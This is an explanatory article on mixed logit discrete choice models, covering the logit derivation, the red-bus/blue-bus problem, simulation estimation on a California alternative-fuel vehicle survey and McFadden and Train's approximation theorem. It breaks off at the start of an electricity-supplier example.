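# Inferring what people prefer from their choices with mixed logit models

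## How a choice model turns choices into utilities

A discrete choice model is a statistical model of how people pick one option from a finite list, such as a way of travelling to work or an occupation. The analyst uses a record of what people chose, and what else they could have chosen, to infer utilities, which are numbers for how much a person values each option. The mixed multinomial logit, usually shortened to mixed logit, is a version that allows tastes to differ between people and estimates how they vary across a population.

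Economists developed these models to forecast demand, and Daniel McFadden of Berkeley shared the 2000 Nobel memorial prize in economics for his part in them. Psychologists later used the same mathematics to explain how children and adults work out what somebody else likes. AI developers fit the two-option case to human comparisons when they train reward models, the learned functions that score an AI system's outputs. All three groups treat a choice as noisy evidence about a utility, because the same person may choose differently on another day and people with the same recorded characteristics may choose differently from each other.

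### From random terms to the logit formula

A random utility model splits the utility of an option i into two parts:

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

The systematic utility Vᵢ is the part of option i's utility that the analyst models from recorded data, such as fare or travel time. The random term εᵢ stands for everything else. A person picks the option with the highest sum, so the probability of choosing i is the probability that Vᵢ + εᵢ exceeds Vⱼ + εⱼ for every other option j.

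Researchers have disagreed about what the random term represents. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists took individual choice to be probabilistic in itself, whereas McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know. The formulas cannot show which view is right. McFadden (1976) observed in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that having one subject draw a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to drawing people at random from a population with differing but stable utility functions and offering each of them a single choice. The same choice data can therefore come from one person whose preferences vary or from a population whose members have different preferences, which causes a practical problem discussed later.

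To get from the definition to a usable formula, the analyst has to assume something about the shape of the noise. The logit follows if every option gets its own independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). (Older papers, McFadden's survey among them, call it the Weibull distribution, a name that now belongs to a different curve.)

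The derivation is short. Suppose that the random term of option i comes out at t. A rival j loses to i if its own random term falls below t + Vᵢ − Vⱼ, which happens with probability exp(−exp(−(t + Vᵢ − Vⱼ))). The draws are independent, so the probability that every rival loses is the product of these terms. It remains to average this product over all the values that t can take, weighting each by its Gumbel density exp(−t)·exp(−exp(−t)). If S is the sum of exp(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) over all the options, i included, the whole expression collapses to the integral of exp(−t)·exp(−S·exp(−t)), and that integral equals 1/S. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(Vᵢ) gives the logit:

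P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

In the logit model, which assumes Gumbel noise, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. Three options with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, get about 67%, 24% and 9% of the choices. Few other noise distributions give such a simple formula. Normally distributed noise gives the probit model, whose probabilities with more than two options are integrals that a computer has to approximate. According to McFadden's survey, if the random terms are independent and share one distribution, only the Gumbel distribution produces the logit formula.

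With just two options the logit becomes what statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

A utility difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Inverting the formula is the simplest case of turning choices into utilities. If a share p of choices goes to A, the utility difference is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). When 88 people in 100 choose A, A's utility is about 2 higher than B's. When all 100 choose A, the estimated difference is infinite, because a larger difference always fits slightly better.

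### What the numbers mean

Only differences in utility affect choices. Adding 10 to every option's utility multiplies the top and bottom of the logit formula by the same factor, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. Analysts usually pick one option, such as the car, and set its utility to 0. A negative utility for the bus then means that a person likes it less than the car, not that the ride is unpleasant.

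The unit of measurement is less obvious. The version of the formula in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account has an extra parameter, σ, which multiplies every utility and is inversely proportional to the spread of the noise:

P(i) = exp(σVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(σVⱼ)

As σ grows without limit, the person always picks the option with the highest systematic utility. As σ shrinks to zero, all options become equally likely. Choice data cannot separate σ from the utilities because only their product enters the formula. Analysts usually set σ to 1, though Bierlaire cautions in *Derivation of the logit model* that the parameter still exists after this normalisation. Utility is then measured relative to the size of the noise. Bhat, Eluru and Copperman give the general variance formula for Gumbel noise in *Flexible Model Structures for Discrete Choice Analysis*, and with σ at 1 it yields a variance of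 π²/6. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.28, so a utility difference of 1 is a bit smaller than one standard deviation of the noise.

A person's scale is the size of their utilities relative to the random term, and people with a larger scale choose more consistently. If one commuter values the train at 2 above the bus with noise of the standard size, and another values it at 4 above the bus with noise twice as large, both take the train 88% of the time. An analyst who finds that one group's utilities are twice as large as another's therefore cannot tell whether its members care twice as much or have half as much noise in their choices. This limits what analysts can do with utilities from different people, including adding them up.

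Ratios escape the problem. In most applications the analyst writes utility as features times taste coefficients:

Vᵢ = β·xᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + …

Here xᵢ lists the features of option i, and each taste coefficient β is the utility a person attaches to one unit of a feature. Suppose the coefficient is −0.05 for a minute of travel and −0.20 for a dollar of cost. The person would then pay 25 cents to save a minute (0.05 / 0.20), or 15 dollars to save an hour. The scale multiplies both coefficients and cancels in their ratio, so this value doesn't depend on the amount of noise. Analysts usually estimate the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. For a logit with utilities of this form, the search is easy because the likelihood function has a single peak.

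Writing utility in terms of features also lets an analyst make predictions about options that nobody has chosen yet. McFadden tested this on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), the electric railway then under construction around San Francisco. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, before BART opened to them, and interviewed the same people again in 1975. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. As he recounts in ACCESS Magazine, the team's models predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He adds that the team was right partly for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would stay on the buses. A forecast of the total can therefore be accurate even when some of the estimated tastes are wrong.

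### The red bus and the blue bus

In a logit model, the ratio of the probabilities of options i and j is exp(Vᵢ − Vⱼ), which depends only on those two options. Adding or removing other options therefore doesn't change their relative odds. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

This property lets an analyst estimate the coefficients from part of the list, ignoring the people who chose anything else. The analyst can also test the assumption by fitting the model once on the full list and once on part of it, and checking whether the coefficients change. But the property also has consequences that hardly anyone would accept. *Modelling travel behaviour* (Varotto, Krueger and Bierlaire, 2022) gives the standard example, in which a car and a blue bus take equally long to get to work and each gets half the commuters. The transport authority then adds red buses that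 differ from the blue ones only in their paint. One would expect the car to keep its 50% and the two kinds of bus to split the rest. But the logit must keep the odds of car to blue bus at one to one, and the red bus is as good as the blue one, so the model predicts that each of the three gets a third of the commuters.

The problem comes from assuming that the random terms for the two buses are independent. Any unrecorded factor that draws a commuter to the blue bus, such as the chance to chat with other passengers, also draws that commuter to the red one. A model with independent terms treats the buses as no more similar to each other than either is to a car.

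Changing the shape of the noise does not help. In an example from McFadden's survey, respondents split evenly when offered a pony and one of two bicycles that differ only in colour. When all three are on offer, half choose the pony and a quarter choose each bicycle. A model in which choices depend only on a single number for each option cannot fit both results, because the pony's number must be higher than each bicycle's to fit the three-way choice but equal to it to fit the two-way choice. McFadden concludes that no formula of this kind avoids the problem unless it takes account of how similar the options are.

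One remedy is the nested logit, which sorts options into groups that share part of their random term. All buses might form one group, for example. This works if the analyst knows the groups in advance. The mixed logit instead lets preferences vary from person to person.

### Averaging over people who differ

The plain logit gives everybody with the same recorded characteristics the same taste coefficients. The mixed logit lets the coefficients vary between people, and it describes the variation with a mixing distribution f(β), the distribution of tastes over the population. The probability that a person drawn at random chooses option i is then the logit probability averaged over that distribution:

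P(i) = ∫ [exp(β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ)] f(β) dβ

The expression in square brackets is the ordinary logit for someone with tastes β. The integral averages this expression over every possible set of tastes, weighting each by how common it is.

The town's even split could come from a divided public, in which half the commuters value a bus at +3 relative to the car and the other half value it at −3. With one bus line, the bus-lovers drive 4.7% of the time and the car-lovers 95.3%, for an average of 50%. When the red buses arrive, those figures fall to 2.4% and 90.9%, and the car's overall share falls to 46.7%. The car loses about 3 percentage points, compared with 17 under the plain logit. The blue bus loses 23 points, so most of the red bus's passengers come from the blue bus, as common sense suggests. The independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds exactly within each half of the town,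 but it fails in the average because the new option appeals mainly to people who were already taking a bus.

How far the car's share falls depends on how deep the division runs:

| Value of a bus relative to the car | Car's share with one bus line | Car's share with two identical lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 50% | 33.3% |
| +1 for half, −1 for half | 50% | 36.6% |
| +3 for half, −3 for half | 50% | 46.7% |
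| +5 for half, −5 for half | 50% | 49.5% |

The share never quite stays at 50%, because the model still gives each bus its own random term, so a second bus adds another chance of a high draw.

As the middle column shows, a town of indifferent commuters and a town split into two camps look exactly alike if each person makes only one choice between a car and a bus. Economists call this a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine the unknown value. Changing the menu separates the towns, as the last column shows, and so does observing repeated choices by the same people. If every trip brings a fresh random term, an indifferent commuter makes the same choice on two successive days half the time, while a commuter in the town with values of +3 and −3 does so 91% of the time. For repeated choices, the analyst multiplies the logit probabilities of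 a person's successive choices before averaging over tastes, because each person's β stays the same from day to day.

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, distinguish two forms that the mixing distribution can take. It may be continuous, such as a normal distribution, in which case the analyst estimates an average taste and a spread for each coefficient. Or it may consist of a finite number of points, each standing for one type of person, and the model is then a latent class model. The integral becomes a sum over the types s, with population shares πₛ that add up to 1:

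P(i) = Σₛ πₛ · exp(βₛ·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βₛ·xⱼ)

A latent class model with two classes of equal size describes the divided town. "Latent" means nobody observes who belongs to which class, although the analyst can let the probability of membership depend on recorded characteristics such as age.

The choice between the two forms affects the answers. If the two camps are replaced by a normal distribution with the same mean of 0 and standard deviation of 3, the car's share after the red buses arrive is about 42% instead of 47%. This is because a normal distribution places many people near the middle, where they are close to indifferent and so more likely to switch. To predict how choices change when the available options change, an analyst therefore needs to know the shape of the taste distribution as well as its mean and spread.

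A mixing distribution can fit well without describing people's tastes. Bhat and colleagues point out that the same mixed logit can be derived by letting people differ in their sensitivity to features or by letting the random terms of similar options be correlated, and that the two are formally equivalent. A spread in the coefficient for buses may mean that some people like buses and others do not, but it may equally reflect something about the buses that the analyst left out, such as crowding on some routes.

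McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate almost any random utility model as closely as desired, but the model does rule out some patterns of choice. Lecture slides from Indiana University's *Random Utility Models 2* note that it always satisfies regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. If more people took the blue bus after a red one was introduced, no mixed logit could fit their choices. The slides also note that the model can violate weak stochastic transitivity, so majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of people rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A. No single set of utilities for the whole group can reproduce these majorities, even though each person's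 choices fit a set of their own.

### Inferring utilities with Bayes' rule

The formulas so far run from utilities to choices. To go the other way for a particular person, one applies Bayes' rule, which Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, in *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, write for a set of utilities u and a sequence of choices c:

p(u | c) = P(c | u) · p(u) / ∫ P(c | u) p(u) du

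The prior p(u) is the plausibility of each set of utilities before anyone sees a choice. The likelihood P(c | u) is the probability of the observed choices if those were the true utilities, and the logit model gives it as a product with one factor per choice. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior p(u | c), the plausibility of each set of utilities after seeing the choices. When the distribution of tastes in a population is known, this mixing distribution is a natural prior, because it describes what we know about a person's tastes before we learn anything particular about them.

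In the divided town, a stranger has an even chance of being a bus-lover. One day she takes the bus when she could have driven. A bus-lover does that 95.3% of the time and a car-lover 4.7%, so the probability that she is a bus-lover rises to 95.3%. A second bus ride raises it to 99.8%. If she drives on the second day instead, it falls back to 50%, because bus-lovers and car-lovers are equally likely to take the bus once and drive once.

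The strength of the evidence depends on what else she could have chosen. If she takes a bus when both the red and the blue one are running, the probability that she is a bus-lover is 91.5% rather than 95.3%, because a car-lover is more likely to take a bus when there are two. If the analyst assumes the wrong menu, the estimated utilities will also be wrong. For example, if a commuter takes the bus every day for a week because her car is at the garage, an analyst who counts the car among her options will conclude with great confidence that she loves buses. Bayes' rule cannot correct this error, because the calculation starts from the assumed menu and way of choosing.

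The prior also prevents the infinite estimate that arose when all 100 people chose A. Very large utility differences fit unanimous choices only slightly better than large ones, so a prior that gives them low probability keeps the estimate finite. With few choices per person, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and its accuracy depends on whether the prior's assumptions are sound.

### From Luce to the first mixed logits

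The idea of random utility is older than the logit. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed it in 1927 to explain why people judge the same pair of stimuli differently on different occasions, and he assumed normally distributed noise. In 1959 another psychologist, Duncan Luce, started with an axiom about choice probabilities, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. He showed that each option must then have a positive number, with choice probabilities proportional to those numbers. In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gerard Debreu objected that the rule goes wrong when two options are close substitutes. The same year, Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block brought both lines of work into economics and proved that every model of Luce's kind is a random utility model for some distribution of the noise.

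McFadden replaced the number Luce gave each option with the exponential of a sum of the option's features, each multiplied by a coefficient. Researchers could then estimate the coefficients from a survey and use them to calculate the number for a new option. By his own account, he was prompted by Phoebe Cottingham's problem of how to analyse decisions on highway routes, and he wrote a program to estimate the model in 1965. His paper on the method, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, circulated as a working paper in November 1972 and was published in 1974.

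McFadden knew about the weakness that Debreu had found, and his 1976 survey already included the integral that defines the mixed logit in a list of unsolved problems. He asked whether anyone could find a plausible distribution of tastes for which the integral has a simple solution, or at least one that a computer could evaluate quickly. The series approximations he knew of converged too slowly to be practical. Two years later, Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a probit model that allows for differing tastes.

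The first mixed logits followed in 1980, in separate papers by Boyd and Mellman and by Cardell and Dunbar. Neither pair found the simple solution that McFadden was looking for. Bhat and colleagues explain that both pairs modeled the market as a whole rather than individual customers, so they had to evaluate the integral only once. Models of individual customers with several varying tastes required advances in simulation, and Bhat and colleagues date the first such models to 1996.

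## Households choosing cars: estimating how tastes vary

In the 1990s California was preparing quotas for vehicles that run on methanol, compressed natural gas or electricity, to reduce air pollution from gasoline. The state wanted to know how many households would accept these vehicles and how large a subsidy it would need to meet the quotas. McFadden and Train used this problem as the worked example in their 2000 paper. Few of these vehicles were on sale yet, so the evidence had to come from hypothetical choices.

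### What the households saw

The data came from a survey used in *A Transactions Choice Model For Forecasting Demand For Alternative-fuel Vehicles* (Brownstone, Bunch and colleagues, 1996), whose model was part of a system for forecasting Californian vehicle demand year by year. From June 1993, interviewers called random telephone numbers across most of urban California and completed interviews with 7,387 households. Of these, 4,747 then answered a mailed questionnaire, and 4,654 gave enough information to use. Homeowners, larger households and higher-income households were slightly over-represented.

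Each question described three vehicles with different fuels and offered each in two body types, which made six options. *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles* (Brownstone, Bunch and Train, 1999) reproduces one of these questions. Its electric vehicle costs $21,000, goes 80 miles on a charge, takes eight hours to recharge at home and reaches 30 miles an hour in six seconds. The natural gas vehicle costs $19,000 and has a range of 120 miles. The methanol vehicle costs $23,000 and has a range of 300 miles. The question also lists fuel cost, top speed, emissions, size, luggage space and how many service stations sell the fuel. The household circles one option, such as the electric car or the electric truck.

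The researchers used only one choice per household because they lacked the resources to clean and code a second. If every household had seen the same menu, these choices could not have shown how much tastes vary, since an indifferent town and a divided town can choose each car in the same proportions. But the survey varied prices, ranges and the other features so much that no two questions were the same. Any evidence about the spread of tastes therefore comes from comparing how different households responded to different menus.

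Brownstone and colleagues point out that people may choose an electric car in a survey to signal that they want cleaner air, but then not buy one. The researchers later combined the survey's hypothetical choices with records of vehicles that some of the households had bought, and concluded that models fitted only to the hypothetical choices gave implausible forecasts. The estimates below come only from the hypothetical choices.

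### Estimating by simulation

A mixed logit probability is an average of logit probabilities over the distribution of tastes, and for most distributions this average has no known exact formula. Approximating it on a grid with ten points per coefficient would take 10,000 logit calculations per household if four coefficients vary, and a million if six do. The analyst would have to repeat these calculations for all 4,654 households each time they tried new parameter values.

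Maximum simulated likelihood replaces the grid with random draws. Brownstone and Train (1999), in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*, fitted the first mixed logit to the car data in this way, and McFadden and Train built on their results. The procedure starts from a trial value for the mean of every coefficient and for the spread (the standard deviation) of each coefficient that varies:

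1. For one household, draw a random number from the standard normal distribution for each varying coefficient. Multiply it by the trial spread and add the trial mean. The result is one possible set of tastes.
2. Compute the ordinary logit probability that somebody with those tastes would choose the vehicle that the household chose.
3. Repeat this for many draws (Brownstone and Train used 250) and average the probabilities.
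4. Take the logarithm of the average, and add up the logarithms for all the households. This sum is the simulated log-likelihood. It is always negative, and a value closer to zero means a better fit.
5. Change the trial means and spreads and do it again, until no change raises the sum.

The analyst keeps the same random draws throughout the search. With new draws at every step, the sum would change even when the trial values did not, and the analyst could not tell whether an improvement came from better values or from chance.

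With too few draws, the simulated probability is still right on average, but its average logarithm is too low. Suppose the true probability is 20%, and the simulation gives 10% half the time and 30% the other half. The average of the two logarithms is the logarithm of 17.3%, so the fit looks worse than it is, and the search will favour values that reduce the simulation error as well as values that fit the choices. In theory, this bias vanishes if the number of draws grows faster than the square root of the number of households. That square root is 68 here, but McFadden and Train warn that samples of moderate size are likely to need considerably more draws than that.

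The second problem is simulation noise. Brownstone and Train recalculated the log-likelihood at the same estimates with ten different sets of draws. The standard deviation of the results was about 5.9 with 50 draws per household and about 1.5 with 250. A probit model that they estimated with 50 draws had a log-likelihood 6.6 higher than the mixed logit's, and they attributed the difference to simulation noise.

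The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the estimates, can mislead too. For the mean coefficient on luggage space, one common formula gives a standard error of 0.43 with 50 draws and 0.48 with 250, so the estimate appears to become less precise with more draws. The more robust formula that McFadden and Train recommend gives 0.90 and 0.59. With 50 draws, the first formula therefore makes the estimate look about twice as precise as it is.

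A mixed logit's likelihood, unlike a plain logit's, may also have several peaks, so a search may stop at one that is not the highest. Using more draws does not fix this.

### What the estimates show

The table gives some of the published coefficients. The second column of figures shows Brownstone and Train's model, in which four coefficients vary across households, and the third shows a model that McFadden and Train added, in which six vary. Both models assume that these coefficients are normally distributed. Figures in brackets are the estimated spreads, and a coefficient without one is the same for every household.

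| Feature and unit | Plain logit | Four coefficients vary | Six coefficients vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (thousands of dollars, divided by log of income) | −0.185 | −0.264 | −0.362 |
| Range (hundreds of miles) | 0.350 | 0.517 | 0.675 |
| Operating cost (tens of cents per mile) | −0.768 | −1.224 | −1.806 (4.453) |
| Stations selling the fuel (fraction) | 0.413 | 0.615 | 0.703 (1.399) |
| Size (0 for a mini, 0.3 for mid-size or large) | 0.935 | 1.435 (7.455) | 1.735 (8.079) |
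| Luggage space (fraction of a similar gasoline vehicle's) | 0.501 | 1.702 (5.994) | 2.263 (7.622) |
| Electric | −0.179 | −1.032 (2.464) | −1.573 (3.380) |
| Natural gas | 0.345 | 0.626 (1.072) | 0.771 (1.104) |
| Log-likelihood | −7,391.83 | −7,375.34 | −7,358.93 |

The plain logit has a small negative coefficient for electric vehicles, which suggests that households are generally a little reluctant to choose one. In the mixed logit, tastes vary widely, with a mean coefficient of −1.03 and a spread of 2.46. Among households without a college education or a very short commute, about a third would prefer an electric vehicle to a gasoline one that matched it in every other listed feature, and many others would need a large inducement to take it. A college education or a very short commute raises the share who prefer electric. Tastes for size also vary. Going from a mini to a large car adds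 0.43 to utility on average, but the spread is 2.24, so roughly 42% of households would rather have the mini.

These spreads may reflect more than differences in taste. The same calculation implies that 39% of households dislike luggage space, which is hard to believe. Brownstone and Train suggest that respondents took the luggage figure as another indication of the vehicle's size. McFadden and Train think the spreads are large enough to reflect similarities between vehicles that the survey left out, as well as differences between people.

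Most of the coefficients are about 40% larger in the second column, the mixed logit, than in the first, the plain logit. The mixed logit attributes part of what the plain logit treated as noise to the varying coefficients. Utility is measured relative to the noise that remains, so the coefficients grow even though households don't care more about price. Ratios of coefficients are safer to compare. For a household with an income of $50,000, an extra 100 miles of range is worth about $7,400 in the plain logit and about $7,700 in the mixed logit. Brownstone and Train conclude that an analyst who only wants to know what people will pay for a feature can skip the mixed logit.

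I would limit that conclusion to the features whose coefficients do not vary. For the same household, the value of going from 75% to 100% of normal luggage space rises from about $2,600 in the plain logit to about $6,300 in the mixed logit. The luggage estimate has a wide margin of error, but the average coefficients that changed most, those for luggage space and the electric constant, are both ones that the mixed logit allows to vary.

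The evidence for some kind of mixing is strong. Twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the four spreads is 33, and if tastes did not vary, chance would produce a figure above 9.5 about one time in twenty. But the mixed logits predict single choices barely better than the plain logit. The probability of the vehicle a household chose, averaged geometrically over all households, is 20.4% under the plain logit and 20.5% and 20.6% under the mixed logits. Blind guessing among the six options would give 16.7%.

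### Where the buyers of a new car come from

The plain and mixed logit forecasts differ when the set of available cars changes. Brownstone and Train describe several such forecasts, though McFadden and Train did not publish any. When a small electric car joins a market of gasoline cars, the plain logit predicts that it will draw the same proportion of buyers from every size of gasoline car, while the mixed logit predicts that it will draw proportionately more from the small ones. This difference was what mattered for California. A household that gives up a small gasoline car saves less fuel and avoids less pollution than one that gives up a large one, so the plain logit would have overstated the benefit of electric cars.

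The size coefficients alone show the effect. Suppose that a market has one mini and one large gasoline car that differ only in size, and that a second mini, identical to the first, enters. For a household of one or two people, the plain logit predicts that each existing car loses 30% of its buyers, whereas the mixed logit predicts that the old mini loses 39% and the large car 17%.

Fuel works in the same way. If a large methanol car then enters the market, the mixed logit predicts that it will draw more buyers from gasoline cars than from the electric car. The only data on refueling are in the listed features, but the estimated spreads make gasoline and methanol the closest pair of fuels, and electricity and natural gas the most distant pair. Brownstone and Train find this reasonable because filling up with methanol, unlike recharging, is much like filling up with gasoline.

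### Choosing which tastes vary, and how

So far the analyst has decided in advance which coefficients vary. Trying every combination by simulation is slow, so McFadden and Train devised a test that needs only plain logits.

Suppose half of all households love big cars and half hate them. The average taste for size is zero, so a plain logit would predict equal shares for a mini, a compact and a large car, but most households would actually choose the mini or the large car. Variation in the taste for a feature therefore shows up as extra choices of the options that are extreme in that feature.

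The test looks for those extra choices. The analyst first fits a plain logit and uses its probabilities to compute the average x̄ of a feature over each menu, so that likelier options count for more. Each option then receives an artificial variable,

z = ½(x − x̄)²

where x is the option's own value of the feature. The analyst fits the plain logit again with these variables added. If they improve the fit by more than chance would explain, tastes probably vary.

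On the car data, adding twelve artificial variables raised the log-likelihood from −7,391.83 to −7,356.61, far more than chance would explain. Six of them stood out: size, luggage space, electric, natural gas, operating cost and station availability. Brownstone and Train had already found the first four by trying models one at a time. Operating cost, which their model had treated as the same for everyone, gave the strongest signal. These results led to McFadden and Train's six-coefficient model.

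The test often misses real differences in taste. In one set of simulations with 1,000 choices, where two groups differed in how much they valued a single feature, a test at the 5% level detected the difference in only 8% of trials. When half the simulated people cared only about one feature and the other half only about another, it detected the difference in 40%. McFadden and Train therefore advise analysts to err on the side of letting too many coefficients vary. They also found other combinations of varying coefficients that fit the car data as well as their own or slightly better, and some of these included features that the test had not flagged. The data therefore show that tastes vary between households but do not establish which coefficients vary.

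The researcher must also choose the shape of the distribution, and a poor choice can badly distort a forecast. Brownstone and Train at first gave eleven coefficients normal distributions, including the one on price. The resulting model predicted that a 20% rise in the price of large gasoline cars would *increase* the share of households choosing a large, expensive one. A normal distribution includes both positive and negative values, so some of the simulated households preferred higher prices, and the price rise made them more likely to choose the expensive car.

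They replaced the normal distribution with a lognormal one, whose values all have the same sign, for price and seven other features that should affect everyone's choice in the same direction. The unrestricted version would not converge, so they fixed the spread of each of these coefficients to equal its mean. The new model's log-likelihood was −7,375.19, against −7,375.34 for the model with four normal coefficients. The fit gave almost no basis for choosing between the models, but the choice of distribution changed the forecast. The lognormal model predicted considerably less switching away from large cars when their price rose. In that model, the people who buy expensive cars tend to be the ones who care least about price, so fewer of them switch.

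McFadden and Train's six-coefficient model gives the operating-cost coefficient a normal distribution with a mean of −1.81 and a standard deviation of 4.45. Taken literally, this implies that 34% of households would rather pay more for every mile they drive, which is the problem the lognormal was meant to solve. The model fits best of the three in the table, but I would not use it to forecast the effect of a fuel tax.

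### Theorem 1: how much a mixed logit can imitate

The car study shows one mixed logit doing better than a plain one, but McFadden and Train's best-known result is about the whole family. They prove in Theorem 1 that mixed logits can approximate any random utility model that meets some mild conditions. For any tolerance, such as a tenth of a percentage point, there is a mixed logit whose choice probabilities are within that tolerance of the true ones for every person and every menu at once. The conditions are that utility is a bounded, continuous function of an option's recorded features, the person's recorded characteristics, and whatever the analyst has not recorded, and that the recorded quantities stay within fixed limits. Menus must also have a maximum length, their options must differ in some recorded way, and exact ties must have zero probability.

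The proof builds the mixed logit in stages. Since ties have zero probability, k can be chosen large enough that the utilities of two options almost always differ by more than 3/k. By a classical theorem, a polynomial can approximate the true utility function with an error of at most 1/k. Each comparison involves two options, so the approximation shrinks the gap between their utilities by at most 2/k. This leaves a gap of at least 1/k, so their order stays the same.

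Next, we add a Gumbel random term, divided by k², to each option's utility. To reverse a gap of 1/k between two options, their Gumbel draws would have to differ by more than k, which has probability 1/(1 + exp(k)). This probability is negligible when k is large, so the person almost always chooses the same option as before.

The last stage turns the polynomial into a mixed logit. Each term of the polynomial multiplies something recorded, which becomes a feature, by something unrecorded, which becomes a coefficient that varies between people. Multiplying all the utilities by k² restores the Gumbel noise to its standard size without changing any choice.

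A household with a favourite size of car makes a simple example. Let v be the favourite, and let utility fall with the square of the distance from it:

−(size − v)² = −size² + 2v·size − v²

The final term is the same for every car, so it doesn't affect the choice. The rest is a linear function of two features, size and size squared. The coefficient on size squared is −1 for everybody, and the coefficient on size is 2v, which varies across households. An ordinary mixed logit can therefore represent a utility that peaks at a middle size, but only because the analyst can add size squared as a feature.

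McFadden and Train point out that the theorem gives no practical guidance on which family of mixing distributions to use or how many terms the polynomial needs. They are somewhat reassured by simulation studies in which simple families, such as latent class models with few classes, captured quite complicated patterns. They also note that the theorem does not guarantee identification. A good approximation exists, but the data may not be enough to determine it, and the estimates may even diverge to infinity. This can happen if the constructed features describe utility exactly and there is no Gumbel noise in reality, because making all the coefficients larger then always improves the fit. McFadden and Train consider this rare in practice, since any real model leaves something out.

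The proof also shows why a model can fit choices well without describing people's tastes. The proof's varying coefficients include the effects of everything the data don't record, including facts about the options, such as how reliable a car is.

### When the list of features is too short

In practice, analysts seldom add squares and products of their features. They enter each feature as it stands and let the coefficients vary. Chang, Narita and Saito (2023) show in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* that, when the options and their features are fixed, such a linear mixed logit can approximate every random utility model across menus if and only if the options' lists of features are affinely independent. This means that no option's list is a weighted sum of the others' with weights, possibly negative, that add up to 1. Three options must not lie on one line, four must not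 lie on one plane, and so on. With J options, the analyst needs at least J − 1 features, and barring coincidences that many is enough.

The survey codes a mini as 0, a compact as 0.2 and a large car as 0.3. If size is the only feature in the model, a household's systematic utility for the compact lies between those for the other two, whatever its coefficient on size. No household can then have the compact as a clear favourite. The model would need a second feature to allow that.

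Adding a constant for each option, the usual way to capture its unrecorded appeal, can make the compact everyone's favourite, but it can't account for every mix of rankings. Suppose half the households in a town rank the cars compact, mini, large, from best to worst, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. The first half prefer the mini to the large car, so their coefficient on size is negative, and the compact needs a positive constant to rank first. The second half have a positive coefficient, and the compact needs a negative constant to rank last, so no single constant works for both halves. Adding size squared as a second feature solves the problem, because the points for the three cars, (0, 0), (0.2, 0.04) and (0.3, 0.09), no longer lie on a line.

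How much this matters depends on the data. A later version of the paper, *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026), examines four DVDs with two features, the price per disc and the number of helpful votes for reviews. A linear mixed logit cannot approximate 12 of the 24 ways to rank the four products. If product 2 disappears, at most 11% of all customers can move to product 4 in such a model, whatever distribution of tastes the analyst chooses, although in a real population all of them might.

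In the paper's example, a shop must drop either product 1 or product 2. Product 3 earns the most, and "product 4" means leaving without buying. A quarter of the customers want product 2 and will leave without it. A linear mixed logit cannot predict that so many would leave, so the manager may drop product 2, hoping they will switch to another product. The 11% limit applies to models without a constant for each product. Free constants remove the limit for any one pair of products, but the model still cannot represent populations like the town above. In the DVD example, the approximation errors disappear after adding the square of each of the two features and the two features multiplied together, for five features in all.

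The two theorems do not conflict, although Chang and colleagues note that neither implies the other. McFadden and Train let the analyst construct as many new features as the approximation requires, and with enough of them the condition on J − 1 features will hold. Chang and colleagues show what happens when the analyst constructs too few. Citing Theorem 1 to defend a particular linear mixed logit with a handful of features is therefore a mistake, because the theorem does not guarantee that such a model is flexible.

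The car study's model has too few features to meet this condition. The study's designers drew the options from 120 combinations of fuel, size and body type, which would require at least 119 features. The model has 21 variables, and at most six of their coefficients vary. Its forecasts can still be right, because the condition is needed only to imitate every conceivable population, including ones in which people rank cars in ways that no real person does. The 2026 paper describes how to use linear programming to find the rankings that a given model cannot represent. An analyst can then consider whether real buyers are likely to hold them.

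Adding features until the condition holds also makes the model harder to estimate, because each feature adds a mean and perhaps a spread. In the car data, 4,654 households with one choice each were already too few to determine which of a dozen coefficients varied.

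## Electricity customers: estimating one person's tastes

The car study recorded one choice per household, which was enough to estimate how tastes vary across California but revealed little about any one household. With a dozen choices from the same person, an analyst can estimate where that person's tastes fall within the population's range. Revelt and Train (1999) did this for residential customers choosing an electricity supplier in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*.

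### Twelve choices between four suppliers

The data came from a survey for the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation. For each question, customers read descriptions of four hypothetical suppliers and said which one they would choose. The survey had 361 participants, who answered up to 12 questions each. Some stopped early, and they made 4,308 choices in total (Train and Croissant 2026, *Exercise 3*).

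The suppliers differed in three ways:

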